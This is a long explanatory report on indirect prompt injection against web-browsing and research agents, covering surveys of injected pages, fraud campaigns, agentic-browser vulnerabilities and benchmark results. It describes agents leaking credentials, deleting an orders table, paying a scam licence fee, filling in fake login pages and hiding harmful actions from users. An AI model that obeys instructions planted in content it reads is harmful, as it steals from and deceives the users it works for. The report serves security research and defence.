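# Prompt injection risk in AI agents that browse the web for long sessions

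## What is indirect prompt injection, and why are web-reading agents exposed to it?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants an instruction in a web page or other content that the model will read while working for a user, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. The attacker only needs to be able to write on a page the model will visit, and doesn't need access to the user's computer or accounts.

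This report covers browsing agents and research agents. A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing, navigating or calling tools (a tool is any program the model can ask to have run, such as a search engine or a mail client). A research agent searches for and reads many sources, then writes a report. Both spend most of their time reading text written by strangers.

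Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would type directly into the model. Greshake and colleagues instead put instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers do not display, and opened the page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. Bing Chat followed the instructions, and in some sessions it kept acting on them for the rest of the conversation. Models have improved a great deal since. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested his own agents in September on a page full of planted instructions, and they obeyed none of them. But the weakness that Greshake and colleagues found remains, because it comes from the way an agent runs.

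### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to compare three hotels in Lisbon and recommend one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs on, and browsing agents use the same one. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for an action, in this case opening the first hotel's page. The software opens the page, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

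Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a page the agent read at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth. He adds that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. When the prompt nears the model's maximum length, the software replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

Agents that work from the screen run the same cycle with screenshots. OpenAI's *Computer use* documents a loop in which the model returns a list of actions, and the developer's software performs them, captures the updated screen and sends it back. OpenAI's *Computer using Agent* describes a model that reasons over both current and past screenshots.

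A session is one continuous run from the user's request to the last action. The model's context is all the text and images it is given when it chooses a step. Each action therefore depends on everything in the context, whoever wrote it.

In the Lisbon example, the agent opens the second hotel's reviews. One of them was written for AI systems and contains an instruction to recommend this hotel whatever the user asked for. The software adds the page to the model's context like any other, so the model must choose its next step from a context that holds instructions from both the user and the reviewer. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes much the same case, in which an instruction hidden in a listing's comments or reviews could make the agent recommend the wrong listing or give away the user's credit card details.

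### Why nobody can simply escape the text

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and run a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this completely. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never executes that text.

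In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no equivalent. A database engine handles commands and data separately. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and the hotel review enters that calculation in the same form as the user's request, with no separate slot to hold it. A filter can't strip out the dangerous characters either, because an instruction in plain English has none and can be phrased in endless ways.

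Developers use special markers to show where the system's instructions, the user's message and a tool's output begin and end, and companies train models to respect a ranking among these sources, known as an instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that the way a passage sounded affected how a model internally represented its source far more than the markers did. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. That reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct markers, 83% with no markers,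 and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in markers for user text.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack's success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifiers measured the least to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but a further experiment suggests that style is the cause. Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning that imitated a model's own, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they had the reasoning rephrased to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, success fell to 10%. The attacked models included OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which newer models have since replaced, so the sizes of these effects may well have changed.

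David C expects that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using those privileges. The resulting advice is to limit what a tricked model can do, for instance by separating the component that reads pages from the one that acts. Chu (2026) coded 116 papers for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and similarly concluded that every surveyed attack on an agent's tool-using layer relied on misplaced trust in where an instruction originated.

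Training can make it rare for a model to follow instructions planted in the pages it reads, but it can't guarantee that the model will always treat those instructions as data. A parameterised query does give that guarantee for user input to a database. Without an equivalent for models, an agent's security has to be measured as a failure rate.

### Direct injection, jailbreaking and misinformation

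In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party who never uses the system writes the injected instruction, and the user is the victim.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to break its own safety rules, for example to obtain a recipe for a weapon. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers confuse it with jailbreaking and then dismiss it as someone else's problem. The planted hotel review asks the agent to recommend a hotel, which no safety rule forbids. The only problem is that the request came from whoever planted the review, not from the user.

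Plain misinformation is harder to separate from prompt injection. If a reviewer lies that the rooms are quiet, the agent may give bad advice, but it is still doing the user's task with poor evidence. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) studies this problem by replacing one, three or five of every ten retrieved passages with false ones. It measures the drift rate, the share of wrong verdicts among the questions on which the agent gave a verdict, so an agent that declines to answer does not count as misled. Injection tests measure whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, so a drift rate is not directly comparable to an attack success rate.

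Injected commands can be hard to separate from ordinary persuasion. In another of OpenAI's examples, text in an apartment listing leads the agent to treat that listing as the required choice regardless of the user's preferences. The text is part command and part sales pitch. A workable test is whether it gives the agent instructions or describes the apartment.

### How a page reaches the model

A web page contains more than a visitor sees, and the way an agent's software reads the page determines which parts enter the context. Visible text nearly always does. Many agents also read the page's underlying markup or its accessibility tree, the structured outline that browsers provide for screen readers. Agents that use screenshots receive whatever the page displays, including advertisements, banners and pop-ups, and *LoginTrap* (2026) lists all of these among the places where researchers have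 planted instructions.

Users cannot see instructions planted in a page's hidden elements, but an agent may still receive them. Saxton tested this by publishing a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions: an HTML comment, a block styled not to display, white text on a white background, an image's alt text (the written description for people who cannot see the picture), a one-pixel element, and a visible note to AI assistants. His text extractor dropped the comment and the alt text but passed on the other four as ordinary page text, because an extractor collects words and ignores the styling that hides them. Another tool might have dropped a different pair. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70% of the instructions planted on real sites were in parts of a page that browsers never render, including comments,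 metadata and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page.

The format in which a model receives a page can also affect whether it obeys instructions planted there. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing such instructions. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Converting a page to plain text evidently removes clues about which words belong to a comment or a footer.

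Keeping an agent on reputable sites gives it only limited protection, because strangers can post on many of them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services because outsiders can write reviews, comments, posts and profiles there. Its illustration puts the instruction in the location field of a calendar event. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) note in *IPI-proxy* that even when companies restrict their agents to a list of approved sites, attackers can still plant instructions in any comment field or third-party widget they can write to on those sites.

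### What the attacker gains

Greshake and colleagues sorted the threats into common computer security categories, such as fraud, intrusion and malware. For someone using a web agent, there are four harms.

- **Data theft.** The agent passes private information to the attacker. Anthropic, in its account of prompt injection against browser agents, gives the example of white text in an email that directs an agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address before it drafts the replies the user wanted.
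- **Unwanted actions.** The agent buys, sends, deletes or changes something. It may perform the action the user requested with one detail altered, so that the Lisbon booking goes through with a different payee.
- **A corrupted answer.** The agent recommends the wrong hotel, leaves out a source or misreports what a page contains. For a research agent, whose product is its report, this can be the entire damage.
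- **A derailed task.** The agent stops, produces nonsense or wastes its time on a side errand.

Data theft is usually the most serious of these, and it requires three conditions that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that meets all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this, including OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, and notes that vendors mostly responded by blocking the route the data took out.

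That route is difficult to close on a browsing agent. Opening a web address transmits it to whoever runs the server, and the address can contain a name or a card number, so any agent that can browse can also send data out. A browsing agent also has to read untrusted content. Private data is often the easiest of the three to remove, so OpenAI suggests running its agent logged out of the user's accounts when the task is only research. If the hotel agent has no access to the user's mail and holds no card details, an attacker can steal little through the planted review. The review can still corrupt the recommendation or derail the comparison, because those harms only require the model to read the review and follow its instructions.

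### How researchers count failures

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. Interpreting it requires knowing what counts as a trial. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, including the hotel comparison, with ten attempts at each. The attack succeeds three times in the hotel scenario, including on the first attempt. It succeeds once in another scenario, on the ninth attempt, and never in the other eight. The rate per attempt is 4 in 100, or 4%. The scenario-level rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, is 2 in 10, or 20%. The rate within *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds in *k* attempts or fewer. Here it is 10% within one attempt, 10% within five, and 20% within ten.

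If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Anthropic reported a per-attempt success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, with its improved safeguards on and an attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment. Under the formula, that rate would give about a 76% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts. This figure shows how much the two measures can differ for the same agent, but it is not an estimate of the actual result, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios and an attacker who learns from failures does not make independent attempts. Anthropic's rate also counts only attacks that the model encountered, so it does not measure how often an agent would encounter one on the open web.

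Test results also depend on whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack is written in advance and used unchanged against each model or defence. This makes comparison easy, but it makes a defence look stronger than it is if its builders have seen the attack. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target behaves. Chen and colleagues observe that most benchmarks fix their hostile content when they are built, whereas a real attacker can go back and edit a comment.

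Utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent still completes, measures how much a defence limits the agent's usefulness. An agent that refused to open any page would have an attack success rate of zero, but it couldn't do tasks that require browsing, such as comparing hotels for the user.

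## What hostile pages have been found, and what have they made real browsers do?

Researchers have studied indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory in two ways. Some search web archives for planted instructions, which gives an idea of how often an agent might encounter one. Others build a hostile page, open it in a commercial product and record what the agent does.

### Counting injected pages

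The best count of planted instructions on the open web comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who studied about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample held 1.2 billion unique web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as www.example.com). A program searched the pages and their headers for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It found 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. After a partly automated, partly manual review, the researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages.

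That is about 8 pages per million. The study's larger total of 11,722 pages includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. The researchers searched them only for pages that matched their phrases. These extra pages help to describe what injections look like, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they did not come from the 1.2 billion addresses.

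The true rate must be higher than 8 per million, though nobody knows by how much. A search for known English phrases misses instructions in other languages, in images and in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login. A hostile site can also show its planted text only to visitors it identifies as AI agents, so the archive's crawler gets a clean page.

An agent's exposure also depends on which sites it visits. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so an agent could read thousands of pages without meeting an injection and then land on a site that has one on every page. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond the 100,000th. Job boards, shopping sites and web hosting companies had raised rates even near the top of the ranking.

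Site operators had written 81% of the confirmed instructions themselves. Another 18% were in material that outside contributors had placed on a platform, such as job adverts. Instructions that a stranger posts on someone else's site, like the planted hotel review, were unusual. Comments and forum posts accounted for less than 2%, on 127 pages, or about one page in 9 million. However, much of what strangers write online is on social media, which Common Crawl barely covers.

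Across the combined collection, 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person using a browser. Just over half were in the headers, which software that gives the model only the page's text would drop. When an instruction was in the body of the page, page authors most often hid it by matching the text's colour to its background, covering it with another element or placing it outside the visible window. The researchers found only 236 instructions that a human visitor could see.

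The researchers checked the Internet Archive and found that 66% of these pages with a copy from a year earlier already had an injection then. Listings and forms change faster, and when the researchers reopened the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone or no longer appeared to an automated browser.

### What the planted text is for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions in the combined collection by apparent aim. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

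| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt automated readers, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the collection must have had text of both kinds. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. A site owner who puts this in a header probably wants to spoil the data of companies that scrape the site, and may never have thought about personal assistants. An assistant that obeyed would still give its user random numbers instead of an answer.

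Promotional text is a more direct threat to users who ask an agent for advice. It includes demands that the model praise a product, cite a page as the authority on its subject or write only positive reviews. Attempts to steal data were far rarer, with 13 instructions across ten pages. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, they would be fewer than one in 100 million of the addresses scanned.

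In April 2026 Google described a similar search of several monthly editions of Common Crawl. Its researchers matched known phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged naturally in its document, and reviewed the results by hand. They found many pranks, including hidden text that told assistants to change their tone of voice. Some site owners, trying to be helpful, asked AI systems to add context to their summaries. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other sites tried to keep agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading.

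Google also found a small number of instructions to steal data, and several that would delete the files on a user's machine if an agent ran them. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the stronger techniques that security researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no page counts, so its figures show a trend but don't provide a second estimate of prevalence.

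### Pages built for fraud

Security companies look for attacks on their customers, so their reports contain more crime than a sample of the whole web would. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on injections in its own monitoring data. It rates their severity by intended harm. Making a model produce irrelevant output is low, manipulating a hiring decision is medium, fraud is high, and destroying data or leaking secrets is critical. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no current agent would obey it.

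Unit 42's most developed example, which it first reported in December 2025, is a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways so that at least one might get past any filter. They were meant to get the page approved by the AI systems that advertising platforms use to review adverts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

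Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, one of which tries to make agents spend money. The attackers built a page that looks like documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly. A coding agent that looks up the library reads, in hidden text and search-engine metadata, that buying a $3 licence key will clear an error. The page takes payment by card or in cryptocurrency and then displays a fake key. Zscaler found ten code repositories by the same author, each linking to a similar site.

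To test the trick, Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The other campaign used a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling models to treat the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the real site. Without the real site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake after reading it alongside other web sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the findings on 6 July.

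The security company Forcepoint also found ten prompt injections on live pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Some were written to commit financial fraud or steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services.

These are all attempts, and there is much less evidence of actual losses. The studies by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues counted text on pages but did not trace what agents did after reading it. Zscaler came closest to showing a loss, because the cryptocurrency wallet in the licence scam had received payments. But those payments don't establish that any agent paid. They were larger than the amount the page requested, Zscaler thinks the scammer may have used the wallet in earlier attacks, and the page also asks human visitors for the same fee.

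### The same-origin policy and seven browsers

Researchers test commercial products by writing a hostile page themselves and watching one particular agent read it. In an early example from August 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave published an indirect prompt injection against Comet, an agentic browser (one with a built-in AI agent) from the AI company Perplexity. Reports of further attacks on Comet and on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, followed that October.

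Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), two University of Washington researchers, report in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that by early 2026 Comet refused at least simple injections. They asked whether, when an injection does get through, the rest of the browser would contain the damage as it does with an ordinary hostile web page.

In an ordinary browser, much of that containment comes from the same-origin policy. An origin is roughly a website's address, made up of the protocol, the domain name and the port. Code from one origin can't read or change content from another unless the other site allows it. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's code can't read the account balance. The policy also covers frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages. Many adverts are frames, so their code can't read the page around them.

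*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of the same-origin policy as preventing scripts from moving data between origins without authorisation. Browsers have never tried to stop a person from reading a balance on a bank's page and retyping it on another site. An agent that sees the whole window can copy data the same way, but it may do so because it is following instructions on a web page.

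Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an attack that exploits this. The user opens the attacker's page, which displays a page from a sensitive site in a frame, and asks the agent for a summary. The agent reads both pages, along with a planted instruction to include the frame's content in the summary and type the result into a form on the attacker's page. The form submits automatically, giving the attacker text that the same-origin policy was supposed to protect.

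This version works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to frame it and the browser still sends the user's login cookies to framed pages. Many sites and browsers now prevent one or the other. The attack also works in reverse. A hostile advert inside a legitimate page can instruct the agent to copy out the page around it. The user opened that page directly, so it doesn't need to be framed.

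The researchers tested seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, including Atlas with and without its Agent Mode. They checked whether each agent read frames from other sites and whether it would type into a page at the user's request. They also tried a very mild injection, in which the user asked the agent to do whatever the page instructed.

| Product | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page for the user | Followed the page's instruction |
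|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

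Four products could therefore read another site's content and type it somewhere else. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft on only one of them, Atlas in Agent Mode, where it worked from both the outer page and the frame. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused to follow the page's instructions. Claude could run code on any page, but only when the user asked. The researchers did not write a more persuasive injection. For those three products, they showed that the browser would not prevent the theft if the model failed to refuse.

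Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the screen displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside any page or frame. The researchers used this ability to show how an attacker might act on another site in the user's name, though again without a working injection. In Comet, they found that details from earlier pages reappeared in later answers, so a false statement on one site could affect what the agent told the user about another.

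The safest products were also the least useful. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Copilot could read other open tabs without asking the user, but it couldn't click or type, so it couldn't directly enter what it read into an attacker's form.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied when the paper came out. The researchers recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Their results apply to the versions available that winter, and these products change quickly. Gemini, for example, gained the ability to type into pages during the study.

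Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) reports attacks on several agentic browsers that ranged from spreading false information to leaking data between sites. Trail of Bits independently reached the same diagnosis, that the cause is the lack of separation between the agent and everything the user is logged in to.

### A puzzle that leaked credentials

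The security company LayerX used prompt injection to steal credentials on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. It published the results in June 2026 under the name BioShocking, after a video game whose hero obeys a trigger phrase.

LayerX's researchers built a page with a puzzle and had a user ask the agent to solve it. The puzzle accepted only wrong answers to simple sums. Once the agent had worked this out and started giving wrong answers, the next step in the game was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site where the user was logged in. The agent copied a username and password from the repository and entered them in the game to win. All six products tested did this. The credentials were test data in a plain text file, and LayerX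 gave no success rate over repeated attempts.

The user had asked the agent to play, so following the page's odd rules was a legitimate part of the task. The agent went wrong when it kept following them into a private account. An agent has to judge how far the user's request extends, because if it ignored every instruction on a web page, it couldn't play a game or fill in a form. LayerX recommends that the software ask the user before an agent reads anything from a logged-in account, which would have interrupted this attack just before the theft.

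LayerX had reported the problem to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. Its published table lists Atlas as fixed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Anthropic tried to fix Claude for Chrome, but LayerX found the patch did not work. On 24 June, Mascellino (2026) gave the same account of the responses in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

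### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome has had a series of further problems in 2026. Unlike the other products in the University of Washington study, it is an extension, a program that users add to an existing browser. Other software must be able to send it requests, and several of its flaws concern which software can do so.

ShadowPrompt was the most serious vulnerability for someone who simply browses the web. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that it let any website send the Claude browser extension a prompt as if the user had typed it, without a click or a permission request. Oren Yomtov of Koi Security found that the extension accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai, and that a page at one of those addresses had a flaw that let attackers run their own code there. According to BeyondMachines, an attacker could have used ShadowPrompt to read private documents and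 send email as the victim. Version 1.0.41 of the extension, released on 15 January 2026, fixed the vulnerability.

In the ShadowPrompt attack, the extension itself delivered the attacker's text as the user's message, so even a model that always ignored instructions in web pages would have followed it.

In late April LayerX disclosed a related flaw called ClaudeBleed. The attack required a rogue extension in the same browser, but the extension needed no special permissions. Claude for Chrome trusted messages from the claude.ai site without checking which program had sent them, so the rogue extension could give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

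Manifold Security then found that a rogue extension could still start those nine tasks by faking a mouse click on claude.ai. Three of them have Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In the default mode, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs at once. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. It also found a setting in the internal web address of Claude's extension that turns off permission checks, but an outside program can't currently reach it.

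Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and closed both reports. It said that it was already tracking the cause of the fake clicks under ClaudeBleed and that only the extension itself uses the permission setting. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* relays the complaint that Anthropic had limited what a caller could ask for without checking who was calling. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found both problems still there. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July.

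The fake click doesn't fit the definition of indirect prompt injection used here, though Manifold classes it that way. The attacker plants no text for the agent to read and can only choose from Anthropic's own prompts. A hostile web page also can't carry out the attack unless the user has installed a malicious extension. An assessment of the risk from reading many pages should therefore include ShadowPrompt and the LayerX puzzle but not the fake clicks.

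### What a demonstration can establish

LayerX's test showed that a web page could lead Atlas from a puzzle into a private repository. But the researchers chose the page, the user's request and the logged-in accounts, so the test doesn't measure how often criminals use this method or how often users create the conditions for it.

The counts of injected pages don't measure how often agents meet hostile pages during ordinary tasks or how often they obey the instructions there, and estimating the risk to a user requires both numbers. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both searched for known phrases, so they could easily have missed a page like LayerX's, because a puzzle with strange rules need not contain any of those phrases. Their rates also describe archived pages, whereas an agent mostly reads pages it reaches through search engines or links, and Zscaler's scammers had worked to get their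 page to the top of the search results.

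## How often do attacks succeed against current agents in tests?

Controlled tests can measure how often an agent obeys a planted instruction once it has read one, which surveys of the web can't. Each test case combines a legitimate task, a planted instruction and a checker that determines whether the attacker's goal was met. In the Lisbon example, the planted review might tell the agent to book a room. The checker can be a short program that searches the booking system afterwards for a reservation the user never requested. This is more reliable than reading the agent's final message, because an agent that has booked the room may not mention it. If the attacker wants to change the recommendation, there is no booking to look up, so researchers can have another language model grade the reply.

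### Starting an attack and finishing it

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, was an early prompt injection test for agents that call tools. WASP, released in 2025, tested agents that operate a screen, which AgentDojo didn't cover. According to *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), WASP's designers ran agents on imitations of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab, chose by hand where to plant each instruction, and used fixed wording. WASP also measured separately whether the agent started to follow the planted instruction and whether it completed the attacker's goal, two outcomes that other tests often merge. In most of WASP's attacks, the agent got no further than starting to follow the instruction.

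An agent that starts carrying out an attack may fail to finish it because it recognises the problem and returns to the user's task, or because it can't work out a long form. That lack of ability protects the user only until a more capable model replaces the old one.

Syros and colleagues kept WASP's distinction but automated the attack with a system called MUZZLE. It first observes an agent doing an ordinary task and ranks the places the agent encounters where an outsider could add text, such as a comment or a reply. It then drafts an instruction for the top-ranked place and revises the wording based on the agent's response. If the attack still fails, it tries another place. One successful run took about 15 minutes. The attacker needs to study a copy of the agent beforehand, but needs only an ordinary user account to plant the finished text.

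The researchers used four imitation websites, including a code host, a forum and a classified-ads site, and made five runs for each combination of goal, model and agent software. Their headline figure of 44 attacks is the number of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal. The runs add up as follows:

| Model and agent software | Runs | Agent adopted the goal | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
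| GPT-4o in Browser-Use | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| GPT-4o in Agent-E | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 in Browser-Use | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in Browser-Use | 15 | 9 | 9 |

GPT-4o in Browser-Use often abandoned an attack partway, especially when the next step was to delete something. GPT-4.1 and Qwen never did so once they had adopted the attacker's goal. Results also depended on the agent software. Agent-E splits the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The planner is told only whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that an attacker has hijacked the browser component.

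Some attacks planted on one website made the agent act on another. In two of five runs, an instruction in a reply to a classified ad led the agent to open a separate database tool, log in with stored credentials, and delete a table of orders.

Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's attacks with WASP's fixed wording over ten runs per website. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's in 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE, because the researchers used only goals for which they already had a confirmed attack. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that a low success rate for fixed wording is weak evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who studies it first. The 44% success rate across all 100 runs doesn't describe agents in late 2026, because OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 long ago. It also isn't a per-attempt rate, because MUZZLE could revise its text within a run.

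### A false login page

One of MUZZLE's most reliable attacks against GPT-4o presented a fake login page as a verification step. The agent entered the user's name and password in four out of five runs. *LoginTrap* tests this kind of attack on a much larger scale.

Researchers cloned 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that made logging in look necessary to continue. The pop-up's button led to a login page they controlled. They wrote each pop-up's text to suit its page, without knowing what any user would ask the agent to do there. They then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages, along with invented personal details, and recorded whether the agents typed those details into the fake login form.

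With the Browser-Use software and four different models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2), agents clicked through to the false login page in 93% of tasks on average and went on to enter private details in 86%. When the researchers kept GPT-4o and changed the agent software, the average was 79%, ranging from 68% to 89%. They also gave each page nine attempts, using three tasks run three times each. In Browser-Use, every page succeeded at least once with every model.

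These are among the highest rates in the 2026 literature, and the test design explains some of that. The attacker controlled the whole page, not just a part of it such as a hotel review. A program had also screened the pop-up texts in advance by asking two language models whether they would click. But the main reason is probably that logging in is a normal part of using the web, so an agent can comply without appearing to leave the user's task. LayerX's puzzle page also exploited the difficulty of telling an attack from a normal step in the task. Google and Anthropic have since released successors to the models tested, and the 86% rate can't be assumed to apply to them.

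### A public competition with 464 attackers

Skilled people are often more inventive than automated attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with human attackers, a competition with a $40,000 prize pool run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the competition, and the paper's co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

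Participants chose from 41 scenarios. The agent called tools in 18, wrote code in 15 and operated a screen in 8. Each scenario began partway through a conversation and had one place for the attacker's text, such as an email, a code comment or a sidebar advert. Participants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

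In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the reply. In one scenario, an email assistant had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so a user who saw only the summary would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

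With duplicates removed, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of all attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the next lowest rates, at 1.0% and 1.3%. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%.

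Failure rates are much higher when measured per scenario. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a trial round). After about 12,000 attempts, its failure rate was 0.5% per attempt and 35% per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas that worked.

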